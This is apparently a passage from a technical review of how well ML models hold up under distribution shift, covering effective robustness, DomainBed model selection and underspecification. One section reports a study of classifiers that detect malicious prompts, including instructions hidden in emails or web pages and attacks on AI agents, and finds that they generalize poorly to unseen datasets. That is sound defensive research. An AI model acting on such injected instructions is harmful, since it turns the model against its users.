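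$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f).$$

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with tiny changes chosen to fool it, shows why both measures matter. One video test scores each network on its worst frame among near-identical neighbours. On that test, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50. These versions lost less accuracy than expected for their ID accuracy only because their ID accuracy was so low.

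To find out whether a past surplus predicts a future one, we can measure surpluses on two shifts and see whether they rise and fall together. Boglioni and colleagues do this with a partial correlation. For each OOD test set $d$, they fit a curve $f^d$ that predicts a model's score on $d$ from its ID score. The residual for model $t$ is

$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t^{\text{ID}}),$$

which is effective robustness with a different baseline. The partial correlation between two test sets is then $\text{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$.

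The invented numbers below show why this step matters. They describe four snapshots of one model during training, with the expected score in brackets.

| Snapshot | ID accuracy | Test A | Surplus on A | Test B | Surplus on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 57 (55) | +2 | 52 (55) | −3 |
| 2 | 70 | 63 (65) | −2 | 65 (60) | +5 |
| 3 | 80 | 73 (75) | −2 | 64 (65) | −1 |
| 4 | 90 | 87 (85) | +2 | 69 (70) | −1 |

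The scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.81, mostly because both rise as the model gets better at the task. ID accuracy alone is more closely correlated with B, at 0.88. Once we remove its effect, the correlation between A and B is −0.67, so a snapshot that does better on A than its ID accuracy predicts tends to do worse than predicted on B.

### Altered images as a guide to real ones

Synthetic shifts are easy to produce, so a track record on them would be useful if it predicted performance on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues checked whether it does by testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 trained or modified to be more robust, and 30 trained on much more data. The table gives the correlation between the models' surpluses on natural shifts and their robustness to two kinds of synthetic shift. Corruptions add effects such as noise,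 blur and fog, while adversarial attacks make small pixel changes computed to cause errors.

| Natural shift | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Video frames (YTBB-Robust) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation, so knowing that a network handles noise and blur unusually well helps very little in predicting how it will do on new photographs. The correlation may be low partly because there was little variation to predict. Even the networks that stood out on ImageNetV2 in the high-accuracy range had surpluses of only 1 to 2 points, so chance accounts for a larger share of the differences between networks.

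The video results are better. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images gave it a surplus of 5.4 points on the YTBB-Robust frames and raised its accuracy there by 6.3 points. Video frames often contain compression marks and motion blur, so the synthetic corruption may resemble part of the natural shift, but Taori and colleagues leave the cause of the gain open.

They also found that some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted surpluses on new photographs better than other synthetic tests did. Yet networks trained on images with altered brightness gained no substantial effective robustness on those photographs. A test can therefore be a fair indicator among models not trained for it, but stop being one once engineers train for it.

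Robustness to synthetic shifts sometimes carries over to other shifts. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained network had a surplus of 22.7 points on it and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. A network trained with two kinds of heavy image alteration had a surplus of 11.2 points. These effects are large, but the same sort of training helped little on new photographs of ordinary objects.

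Wenzel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about corruptions with a different design. They fine-tuned nine types of ImageNet-pretrained network on 36 datasets, grouped into ten tasks. Datasets within a task share the same classes but differ in source or style. They tested each network on fresh data from its own dataset and on the task's other datasets, which gave 172 pairs of ID and OOD data. For each pair, they computed the rank correlation between a possible predictor and OOD error, then averaged the correlations, weighting every task equally.

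ID error scored 0.49 on this scale, and error on corrupted copies of the ID test images scored 0.44. After adjustment for ID error, the second score fell to 0.01. The two errors had an average correlation of 0.68, so error on the corrupted images mostly measured ordinary accuracy again.

### Other domains of the same task

Error on real data from other domains was a much better predictor. For example, to predict how a network trained on photographs would do on cartoons, Wenzel and colleagues used its average error on paintings and sketches. This predicted the error on cartoons better than ID error did, and it still provided significant information after the adjustment. They call it the most reliable way to choose a model of those they considered. This result is the best evidence that a track record can add information.

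How much it can add depends on how ID and OOD accuracy relate to begin with. When Wenzel and colleagues plotted one against the other for each pair of datasets, they saw four patterns:

| Pattern | Meaning | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Better ID accuracy brings better OOD accuracy | OfficeHome and DomainNet, which mix photographs with drawings |
| Vertical line | Networks with almost equal ID accuracy differ widely on the new data | SVIRO, simulated car interiors |
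| Horizontal line near zero | Every network fails on the new data | Some camera-trap locations in Terra Incognita |
| Shapeless cloud | ID accuracy and OOD accuracy are almost unrelated | Other camera-trap locations |

A record on past shifts is most useful when the plot of accuracy on shifted data against ID accuracy forms a vertical line, because the networks then differ on shifted data but ordinary tests can't separate them. A record adds little when the line rises, since ID accuracy already explains most of the differences, or when it is horizontal, since the networks all do about equally well on shifted data. None of the 172 plots showed a falling line, so maximizing ID accuracy was never systematically harmful on these data.

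Wenzel and colleagues also observe that, in the vertical pattern, the order of the networks seems largely random from one pair of datasets to another. A track record could still be useful if the order changes mainly when the training dataset changes. A network fine-tuned on one car interior may be consistently good on several others, even though a network of the same type fine-tuned on a different interior is not. In that case, the record would apply to the particular fine-tuned network and would be weak evidence about its architecture.

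Some differences do seem to be related to the type of network. Averaged over the ten tasks, a vision transformer called ViT-B and a ResNet-50 both had 87.6% ID accuracy, but ViT-B had 61.6% OOD accuracy and the ResNet-50 had 59.4%. This table shows the comparison for six of the tasks.

| Task | ID: ViT-B | ID: ResNet-50 | OOD: ViT-B | OOD: ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 93.7 | 94.6 | 58.5 | 50.1 |
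| OfficeHome | 83.7 | 82.0 | 63.3 | 56.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 97.6 | 96.4 | 85.2 | 80.5 |
| SVIRO | 97.7 | 97.5 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| Terra Incognita | 84.5 | 82.4 | 30.3 | 30.2 |
| VLCS | 86.3 | 86.3 | 65.9 | 67.5 |

On PACS, the transformer had slightly lower ID accuracy but was 8 points better on new domains. Someone who chose the transformer for the other tasks based only on that result would have been right on most of them. It had the higher OOD accuracy on seven of the ten tasks, including PACS, though some of the margins are tiny and the averages have standard errors of a few points. It would have been the wrong choice on VLCS, which combines four collections of ordinary photographs.

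The transformer had also seen more images before fine-tuning, which may explain its advantage. Taori and colleagues found that only training on larger and more varied data produced surpluses on several natural shifts. Even that didn't always work, and one network trained on 300 million images had a surplus of −0.2 points on ImageNetV2. If a good record is mainly a sign of better pretraining, there may be easier ways to find well-pretrained networks. In Wenzel and colleagues' study, the original network's ImageNet accuracy was among the strongest predictors of OOD error after adjusting for ID error, and its results on the ImageNet variants added little more.

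The adjustment itself deserves some caution. Wenzel and colleagues removed the effect of ID error from the OOD error they wanted to predict, but not from the predictor. For ordinary linear correlations, this one-sided version is related to the partial correlation by

$$r_{\text{one-sided}} = r_{\text{partial}}\sqrt{1 - r^2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the predictor and ID error. With $r = 0.68$, the one-sided figure is about 73% of the partial correlation. This makes the held-out result look slightly weaker than it is, and it can't explain why corruptions scored only 0.01.

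The method could also make the held-out domains look more informative than they are. Wenzel and colleagues predicted OOD error from ID error with a straight line, although they note that some trends were not straight. If the true relationship is curved, the residuals still depend partly on ID error. Another domain with a similar curve would then appear to add information that a curve fitted to ID error alone would have captured.

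The four tasks from WILDS also had only one OOD dataset each, so this test couldn't include them. One of them is Camelyon17, the tumour data on which ID accuracy was a poor guide. The support for held-out domains therefore comes from collections of photographs, drawings, simulated cars and camera traps, with no hospital data.

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, provide further support from more than 100,000 models. They compared 26 methods, from simple image alterations to foundation models used without further training, on 168 pairs of source and target data. Some pairs combined several shifts, such as a new domain and a spurious correlation. A model that improved on one shift tended to do well on others too. This result is useful for choosing between methods, but it doesn't by itself establish that surpluses carry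 over, because a method that makes a model better at the task in general will also improve its results on many shifts.

### Tests built to expose particular weaknesses

Researchers often build language test sets to expose a specific shortcut that models learn. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, many models learn to answer "yes" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. The HANS test set contains sentence pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. PAWS contains pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, and ANLI contains examples that people wrote to fool earlier models.

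Boglioni and colleagues used these three datasets and five more conventional ones. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on either SNLI or MNLI and tested them on the other seven. The next table compares the largest model in each family after training on 128 examples from SNLI. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Test set | Contents | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
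| SNLI (ID) | Image captions | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | Speech and writing of many genres | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | General inference | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| HANS | Cases where simple habits fail | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | Examples written to fool models | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| PAWS | Nearly the same words, reordered | 49.7 | 69.6 |

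OPT beat OLMo2 on both MNLI and SciTail despite its lower in-distribution accuracy, so a buyer with only those two results would have chosen OPT. But on PAWS, OLMo2 was 20 points ahead.

The two models in a comparison like this differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, so Boglioni and colleagues followed each model through fine-tuning, scored it repeatedly on all eight datasets, and computed partial correlations from three runs. They found no general pattern. The partial correlation between two test sets could be strongly positive for one model and negative for another, and a single model could have a positive correlation for one pair of test sets and a negative one for a different pair. Neither larger models nor a particular training set made the correlations consistently stronger. Using straight lines instead of flexible curves to remove the effect of ID accuracy made little difference.

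This is the most direct test of whether surpluses are correlated, but the design makes a stable pattern hard to find. Neighbouring snapshots of a model share almost all their training, so they aren't independent observations. Two surpluses that both drift slowly during a run can correlate strongly, in either direction, by coincidence. Some surpluses were also probably mostly noise, such as OPT's on WNLI and PAWS, where it was close to guessing throughout. The experiments covered one task, and Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the models had seen any of the test sets during pretraining. The changing signs are a good reason not to rely on a single test set, but they are weaker evidence that no stable relationship exists between different models.

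However, a comparison between models offers little reassurance. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) studied compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model that has learned the word "jump" on its own might later have to carry out "jump twice". They trained six kinds of model on four datasets and scored them on 18 divisions of the data into training and test sets. Four of these divisions were random, and the other 14 tested some kind of new combination.

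Sun and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, a fraction $(1 + \tau)/2$ of model pairs are in the same order on both tests.

| Tests compared | Average $\tau$ | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| A test with itself, using different random seeds | 0.76 | 88% |
| Two tests written by people | 0.54 | 77% |
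| Two synthetic tests | 0.22 | 61% |
| One synthetic test and one written by people | 0.19 | 60% |
| All pairs of different tests | 0.22 | 61% |

An average agreement of 61% is not much better than a coin toss. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of tests reached 0.7, Sun and colleagues' threshold for high agreement. BART, a pretrained language model, scored 99.1% on the ordinary test in SCAN, a synthetic dataset of simple commands, but 0.4% on SCAN's test of new combinations with "jump". T5, another pretrained model, scored 95.0% on the "jump" test.

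Tests said to measure the same skill still ranked models quite differently. Tests that used the same kind of new combination on different datasets had an average $\tau$ of 0.32, compared with 0.38 for tests that used different kinds of combination within one dataset. Even changing the vocabulary changed the rankings. When Sun and colleagues replaced some words with meaningless strings, the $\tau$ between the original and altered versions of a test ranged from 0.23 to 0.69.

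Sun and colleagues did not adjust for ID accuracy, so their rankings still included any general advantage that some models had over others, and the tests still disagreed. Some of the best agreement was between an ordinary test and a test of new combinations. The ordinary test on GeoQuery, a set of geography questions, had a $\tau$ of 0.84 with one of the harder tests on a different dataset, which was higher than for nearly all pairs of hard tests. But with only six kinds of model, a few changes in rank can alter $\tau$ considerably, and the $\tau$ of 0.76 between reruns shows that the random seed alone causes some of these changes.

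### Reruns of one recipe

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. These models may still have learned different things, and a shift can reveal the difference. They can come from training runs with different random seeds, which determine details such as a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Engineers usually treat such runs as interchangeable if their ordinary test scores match, and the researchers argue that this is often a mistake.

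With underspecification, the training data don't determine which features a model relies on, so the choice can depend on the random seed. If the training data instead favored a shortcut so strongly that every accurate model learned it, reruns would tend to fail together.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, varying the seed and how they initialized the new layers. The corrupted images in the table below are the most severe versions in ImageNet-C, and the standard deviations show how much the networks differed.

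| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | Standard deviation | BiT: mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |

Two ResNet-50s chosen at random would usually score within a few tenths of a point of each other on ordinary photographs, but could easily be 3 points apart on pixelated ones. A network's accuracy under one corruption also gave little indication of its accuracy under another. For every pair of corruptions that D'Amour and colleagues report, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation included zero.

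The results rule out correlations strong enough to pick the best rerun from one stress test alone, but they don't prove that the corruptions were unrelated. With 50 networks, an observed correlation of 0.27 would still have a confidence interval that included zero, and the true value could then be as high as about 0.5.

The language results were similar. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an older language model, five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MNLI. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on ordinary test data from the same genres. Their scores varied far more on HANS and on a suite of tests with spelling errors, irrelevant phrases and other complications. Scores on different tests were mostly weakly correlated, except for some pairs of tests aimed at the same weakness, where a model's score on one helped predict its score on the other.

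A medical example is closer to a real track record. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in their starting weights for fine-tuning. On images from the four camera types in the training data, two of the classifiers gave probabilities that matched the true frequency of disease about equally well. On a fifth camera type, one of the two matched it clearly better than the other. Their results on the first four types gave no reason to expect this difference. The evidence is limited because only 287 images came from the new camera type, but the ten classifiers varied more on those images than sampling error would readily explain.

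A model's record on past shifts doesn't automatically apply to a retrained version. If a supplier reruns the same recipe with a new seed, ordinary accuracy may change by less than a tenth of a point while accuracy on past shifts changes by several points. The supplier would need to repeat the old tests before claiming the old record for the new model.

### Why the studies disagree

A simple model accounts for much of the disagreement. Suppose that model $m$'s surplus on shift $d$ has three independent parts:

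$$e_{m,d} = g_m + h_{m,d} + n_{m,d}.$$

The first part, $g_m$, is a general advantage that the model has on every shift. The second, $h_{m,d}$, is an advantage specific to shift $d$, and $n_{m,d}$ is measurement noise. If these have variances $\sigma_g^2$, $\sigma_h^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$ across the models in a study, the correlation between surpluses on two shifts is

$$\frac{\sigma_g^2 + c}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_h^2 + \sigma_n^2},$$

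where $c$ is the covariance between the specific advantages on the two shifts. It is positive if the shifts reward the same features, and negative if a feature that helps on one does harm on the other.

The table uses invented values, with $\sigma_h^2 = 4$ and $\sigma_n^2 = 1$ throughout. The varied networks have $\sigma_g^2 = 9$, and the reruns of one recipe have $\sigma_g^2 = 0.25$.

| Models compared | Relation between the shifts | $c$ | Correlation of surpluses |
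|---|---|---|---|
| Varied networks | Related | 2 | 0.79 |
| Varied networks | Unrelated | 0 | 0.64 |
| Reruns of one recipe | Related | 2 | 0.43 |
| Reruns of one recipe | Unrelated | 0 | 0.05 |
| Reruns of one recipe | Opposed | −2 | −0.33 |

So the same two test sets can give a high correlation in one study and almost none in another because the models differ in different ways. Wenzel and colleagues had two conditions that favour a high correlation. Their networks varied in architecture, pretraining and fine-tuning, so some could have large general advantages over others, and their held-out domains belonged to the same task as the target. D'Amour and colleagues held nearly everything but the seed fixed, which removes most of the general advantage. The remaining differences were mostly specific to each test, and the pairs of language tests that targeted the same weakness fit the row for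 related shifts.

Boglioni and colleagues also removed most of the general advantage by comparing a model only with earlier and later versions of itself. With their purpose-built tests, the same change in a model may help on one test and hurt on another. For example, a snapshot that relies more on shared words may score higher on a conventional dataset, where shared words are often a fair clue, and lower on HANS, where they mislead. This depends on which habits a model picks up during fine-tuning, which could be why the correlation between the same two tests had different signs for OPT and OLMo2. Boglioni and colleagues did not test this explanation.

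Taori and colleagues compared widely varied networks, so under this model we would expect a correlation above 0.24. But many of those networks were trained against a particular synthetic shift. Such training can produce a large advantage specific to the synthetic tests without any general one, which increases $\sigma_h^2$ for those tests and lowers the correlation. Even within the synthetic tests, Taori and colleagues found that networks trained on some corruptions were mostly robust only to those. Sun and colleagues likewise found much better agreement between tests written by people than between synthetic ones, although their six kinds of model were also quite varied.

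How much weight a record deserves therefore depends partly on which classifiers are being compared. If a hospital is comparing classifiers from two suppliers, they will differ in architecture and training data, so a consistent surplus at several similar hospitals may well reflect a general advantage. A supplier choosing among ten reruns of its own classifier has much less reason to expect the one that does best at one hospital to do best at the next.

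## Choosing a model by its results on held-out domains

Engineers who train a classifier usually try many settings, such as different learning rates, and then choose one of the resulting networks. They could choose the settings that did best on domains left out of training, which amounts to trusting a track record. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested this approach in DomainBed, and on average it did worse than ordinary validation, which uses fresh data from the training domains. Standard training (ERM) reached 63.2% accuracy on new domains when they chose by held-out domains and 66.6% when they used ordinary validation. However, more than half of that difference comes from one artificial dataset, and much of the rest comes from camera-trap photos, where the results are noisy.

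### Three ways to choose

Suppose a model must recognize objects in sketches after training on photographs, art and cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for each training method. They split every domain into a large part, used for training or final scoring, and a small part, used to choose between the combinations.

In training-domain validation, researchers train one network for each combination of hyperparameters on photographs, art and cartoons together. They keep the network with the highest accuracy on small parts of those three domains that were set aside from training. This assumes that the new data will resemble the training data, which is doubtful when the new data are sketches.

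Leave-one-domain-out validation requires training 60 networks during the search instead of 20. For each combination, researchers train one network without photographs and score it on photographs, then do the same for art and for cartoons. They choose the combination with the best average score and use it to train a new network on all three domains, so the network that people will use is not one of the 60 they scored. This method assumes that past and future domains come from one population, or meta-distribution, and that the aim is the best expected accuracy across it.

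The third method is an oracle, which picks the network with the highest accuracy on the small part of the sketches. Nobody facing a new domain has those labels, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to benchmark a method. They use it to find out how much accuracy a better choice of network could have gained. To limit the oracle's advantage, they score each network only once for it, at the end of training, so it can occasionally do worse than the other two methods.

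### What DomainBed found

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied all three to 14 training methods and seven datasets and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks in all. The table gives ERM's accuracy on new domains, with averages over six datasets calculated from the published results.

| Dataset | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 |
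| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 46.1 | 41.4 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Average | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| Average without Colored MNIST | 69.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 |

All 14 methods averaged 2.1 to 5.0 points lower with leave-one-domain-out validation than with training-domain validation. For ERM, Colored MNIST accounts for about 60% of the drop. Without it, the drop is 1.5 points, mostly from the camera traps and PACS.

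The camera-trap result is uncertain. At one location, ERM's accuracy under leave-one-domain-out was 34.4% with a standard error of 5.6 points over three repeats, so single repeats varied by about 10 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reported 47.5% for the same method and location in the July 2020 version of the study. Three of the 14 methods also did better on the camera traps with leave-one-domain-out. Outside Colored MNIST, then, the evidence that held-out domains worsen or improve the choice of model is fairly weak.

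The oracle, which chooses models using data from the test domain, didn't gain much either. Without Colored MNIST, it beat training-domain validation by an average of 1.4 points, and over 80% of that came from the camera-trap dataset. In a larger search on PACS, with 100 combinations of settings, the oracle reached 88.0%, training-domain validation 85.2% and leave-one-domain-out validation 84.4%. So the larger search contained better networks, but neither method that works without test data selected them.

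Wenzel and colleagues found that error on other domains was the best predictor of error on a new one, but they compared nine types of network. DomainBed's candidates for a given method shared an architecture and, outside the two digit datasets, the same pretraining. These candidates probably differed less in how well they did across domains in general, which would make their track records less useful for choosing between them.

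DomainBed also casts doubt on the records of published training methods. Many earlier papers did not explain how they chose their settings, so some may have used the test domain to choose them. On the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared their ERM networks with published results, ERM averaged 81.9%, against 81.6% for the best published competitor on each dataset. ERM did this well partly because they used a larger network than some earlier work had. When they ran all the methods themselves, none beat ERM by more than a point under training-domain validation. CORAL, which trains a network to produce similar internal features in every domain, beat ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out, but no method's gain over ERM was statistically significant.

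### Why a held-out domain misleads on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in red or blue, which a network has to sort into two classes. A digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every domain. Its colour matches the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third, so colour is a shortcut whose correlation with the label reverses in the third domain. The table shows ERM's accuracy on each domain after training on the other two.

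| How often colour matches the label in the test domain | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71.7 | 50.0 | 71.8 |
| 80% | 72.9 | 50.1 | 72.9 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 28.7 |

The low scores make sense given what each network would learn. Suppose the test domain is the one where colour matches the label 90% of the time. In the two training domains combined, colour matches about 45% of the time, which makes it nearly useless for predicting the label, so a network trained on both learns the shapes and gets close to 75% accuracy.

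Leave-one-domain-out validation, however, trains on one of those domains at a time and tests on the other. In the 80% domain, colour is a better clue than shape, so a network trained there learns colour and is right only 10% of the time on the other domain. A network trained on the 10% domain learns the opposite colour rule and is right 20% of the time on the 80% domain. The average is 15%, while a network that has learned nothing scores 50% on both. Validation therefore selects settings that stop a network from learning, and the final network scores 50%.

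The other failure occurs when the test domain is the one where colour matches 10% of the time. Networks that rely on colour now score 80% and 90% on the held-out domains, an excellent average of 85%, but only 10% on the test domain. This explanation is inferred from the accuracies in the table, but it fits them closely.

More training domains might prevent the first failure, since each network would train on data in which the link between colour and label varied. They wouldn't prevent the second if each colour usually went with the same label in all of them. Better settings existed. Invariant risk minimization, a method that looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain, reached 58.5% on the 10% domain when the oracle was used to choose its settings, but averaged 23.1% with leave-one-domain-out and 10.2% with training-domain validation.

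Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the domain affects the relation between image and label. It is an extreme case and a poor guide to how often results on held-out domains are misleading in practice.

### A separate validation domain

Another approach is to keep one domain for choosing and a different one for testing. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues used the tumour classifier's fourth hospital for choosing and its fifth for testing. This approach scores the network that will go into use, and it needs only one network per combination of settings. But the network can't train on the validation domain, and the choice depends heavily on that one domain being like the next. The tumour classifier did much worse at the fifth hospital than at the fourth, so the validation score was a bad forecast of performance at the fifth. The score may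 still have been a good way to choose between candidates if they all lost about the same amount.

The oracle uses validation data from the test domain itself, so it gives a rough idea of how much a validation domain resembling the test domain could help. It raised ERM's result by 1.4 points on the six datasets other than Colored MNIST. A domain that only resembled the test domain would probably help less, at least when the candidate models are as alike as they were in DomainBed. Some researchers have suggested choosing settings on a different dataset, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that this depends on how closely the datasets are related.

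A held-out domain may also be less new to the model than it seems. Except on the two digit datasets, every DomainBed network started from one already trained on ImageNet. Yu (2024) argues in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that ImageNet's images and labels may resemble those of the test domain. In Yu's experiments, relying more on the pretrained network and less on the new training data could raise test-domain accuracy in many common setups. Some training settings may therefore score best on a held-out domain because they preserve what the network learned from ImageNet.

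### Held-out datasets of malicious prompts

Leaving domains out can also help estimate how well a classifier will do on a new domain, and the case for this use is stronger. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. Some of these prompts ask for harmful content, and others hide instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts, fed the prompts to a language model, and trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations.

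In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the AUC was 0.912. (Two of the 18 datasets were so similar that Fomin merged them for this test.) The gap appeared with other language models too:

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on held-out datasets |
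|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

All four look nearly perfect and nearly equal in cross-validation, but their results are worse and differ more on the held-out datasets. Some of the drop may come from pooling scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, which can be on different scales, but accuracy also fell on individual datasets. The next table compares accuracy on new prompts from a dataset used in training with accuracy when that whole dataset was left out. The two columns use different samples of prompts, so small differences mean little.

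| Dataset | Familiar dataset | Held-out dataset |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| mosscap | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| qualifire | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| enron | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| deepset | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| safeguard | 97.9 | 96.7 |

Accuracy on familiar data is a poor predictor of how much accuracy drops on new data. The classifier was slightly more accurate on mosscap than on safeguard when both were familiar, but 17 points less accurate on mosscap when they were new.

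One likely reason is that 11 of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. A classifier can label prompts from these datasets correctly just by recognizing their source, and Fomin found that a separate classifier could identify the source with 96.6% accuracy. This can't explain everything, since four of the six datasets in the table contain both kinds of prompt and still show gaps. Fomin also identified 14 features that seemed to act as shortcuts, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. The classifier may have had other features that provided the same information, so this result doesn't show whether shortcuts caused the gap.

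Removing the activation directions that best identified the dataset slightly lowered overall accuracy. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one held-out dataset of malicious emails but fell by 34 points on InjecAgent, a set of attacks on AI agents. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

Fomin warns that a score on held-out datasets will still be too optimistic if the datasets were built in similar ways, and that it doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the classifier. A good result also doesn't necessarily carry over to a classifier built on another language model. When InjecAgent was held out, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in that dataset, while the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

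### Choosing with three or four domains

Most DomainBed datasets have three to six domains, so there are very few on which to compare models. Fomin's larger collection lets us check how much this matters. For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin compared a classifier that used the raw activations with one that used features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a long list of more interpretable features. Average accuracy over the 17 held-out datasets was 80.6% with the raw activations and 76.4% with the autoencoder features.

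Someone with only three of those datasets could easily have made the wrong choice. The autoencoder features have the higher average in 181 of the 680 possible sets of three, or 27%. They score higher on nine of the 17 datasets, mostly by small margins, but 37 points lower on BIPIA, a dataset of instructions hidden in emails, code and other text.

If the difference between two candidates varies across domains with standard deviation $s$, its average over $k$ independently chosen domains has a standard error of

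$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Here $s$ is about 10.6 points. With three datasets the standard error is about 6 points, which is more than the 4-point difference we want to detect. Testing more prompts from the same three datasets wouldn't reduce the standard error much, because the variation is between datasets.

Choosing among many candidates also inflates the winner's score. If 20 combinations of settings are equally good, and chance gives each one's average an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 5.6 points better than it is, on average. Its score therefore shouldn't be used as a forecast. The forecast should come from another domain that played no part in the choice.

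The same problem arises when a validation set has very few examples of the group that matters. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of correcting networks that rely on shortcuts, using small datasets in which the shortcut nearly always led to the right answer. They deliberately kept the shortcut in the validation data, as often happens in practice, so a network could score well there and still fail without it. They conclude that having so few validation examples without the shortcut made the choice of models and settings unreliable. If a validation set has only four such images, one lucky answer changes the accuracy on that group by 25 percentage points. Many earlier studies avoided this by validating on data with plenty of these examples.

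### Choosing a training method

Track records seem more useful for choosing between training methods on the same task than on a different one. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods for networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and chose all settings by training-domain validation. One task was to diagnose motor faults from vibration and sound, with four operating conditions as the domains.

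| Method | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.3 | 83.9 | 76.3 | 77.2 |
| MOOSA | 51.1 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 83.9 |
| GMP | 47.5 | 91.7 | 89.2 | 81.6 |
| MBCD | 42.9 | 83.7 | 79.3 | 70.6 |

For each condition, suppose we pick whichever of the nine methods has the best average on the other three. We would pick GMP for condition 1 and MOOSA for the rest, and average 77.3%, compared with 69.9% for ERM. The record is useful here for choosing a method, but it doesn't show how hard condition 1 is. ERM averages 79% on the other three conditions and 42% on that one. This calculation somewhat overstates how useful the record is, because the scores used to pick each method came from networks that had trained on the condition we are trying to predict.

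The ranking changed on other tasks. MBCD was the best method at recognizing kitchen activities from video and sound, with 64.9% against ERM's 59.8%, but it had the lowest average of all nine methods on the motors. An engineer who chose MBCD for the motors because of its kitchen results would have done slightly better with ERM. On judging sentiment from video, sound and text, MOOSA beat ERM by only one point, and MBCD was three points worse than ERM.

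## How the kind and strength of a shift limit what carries over

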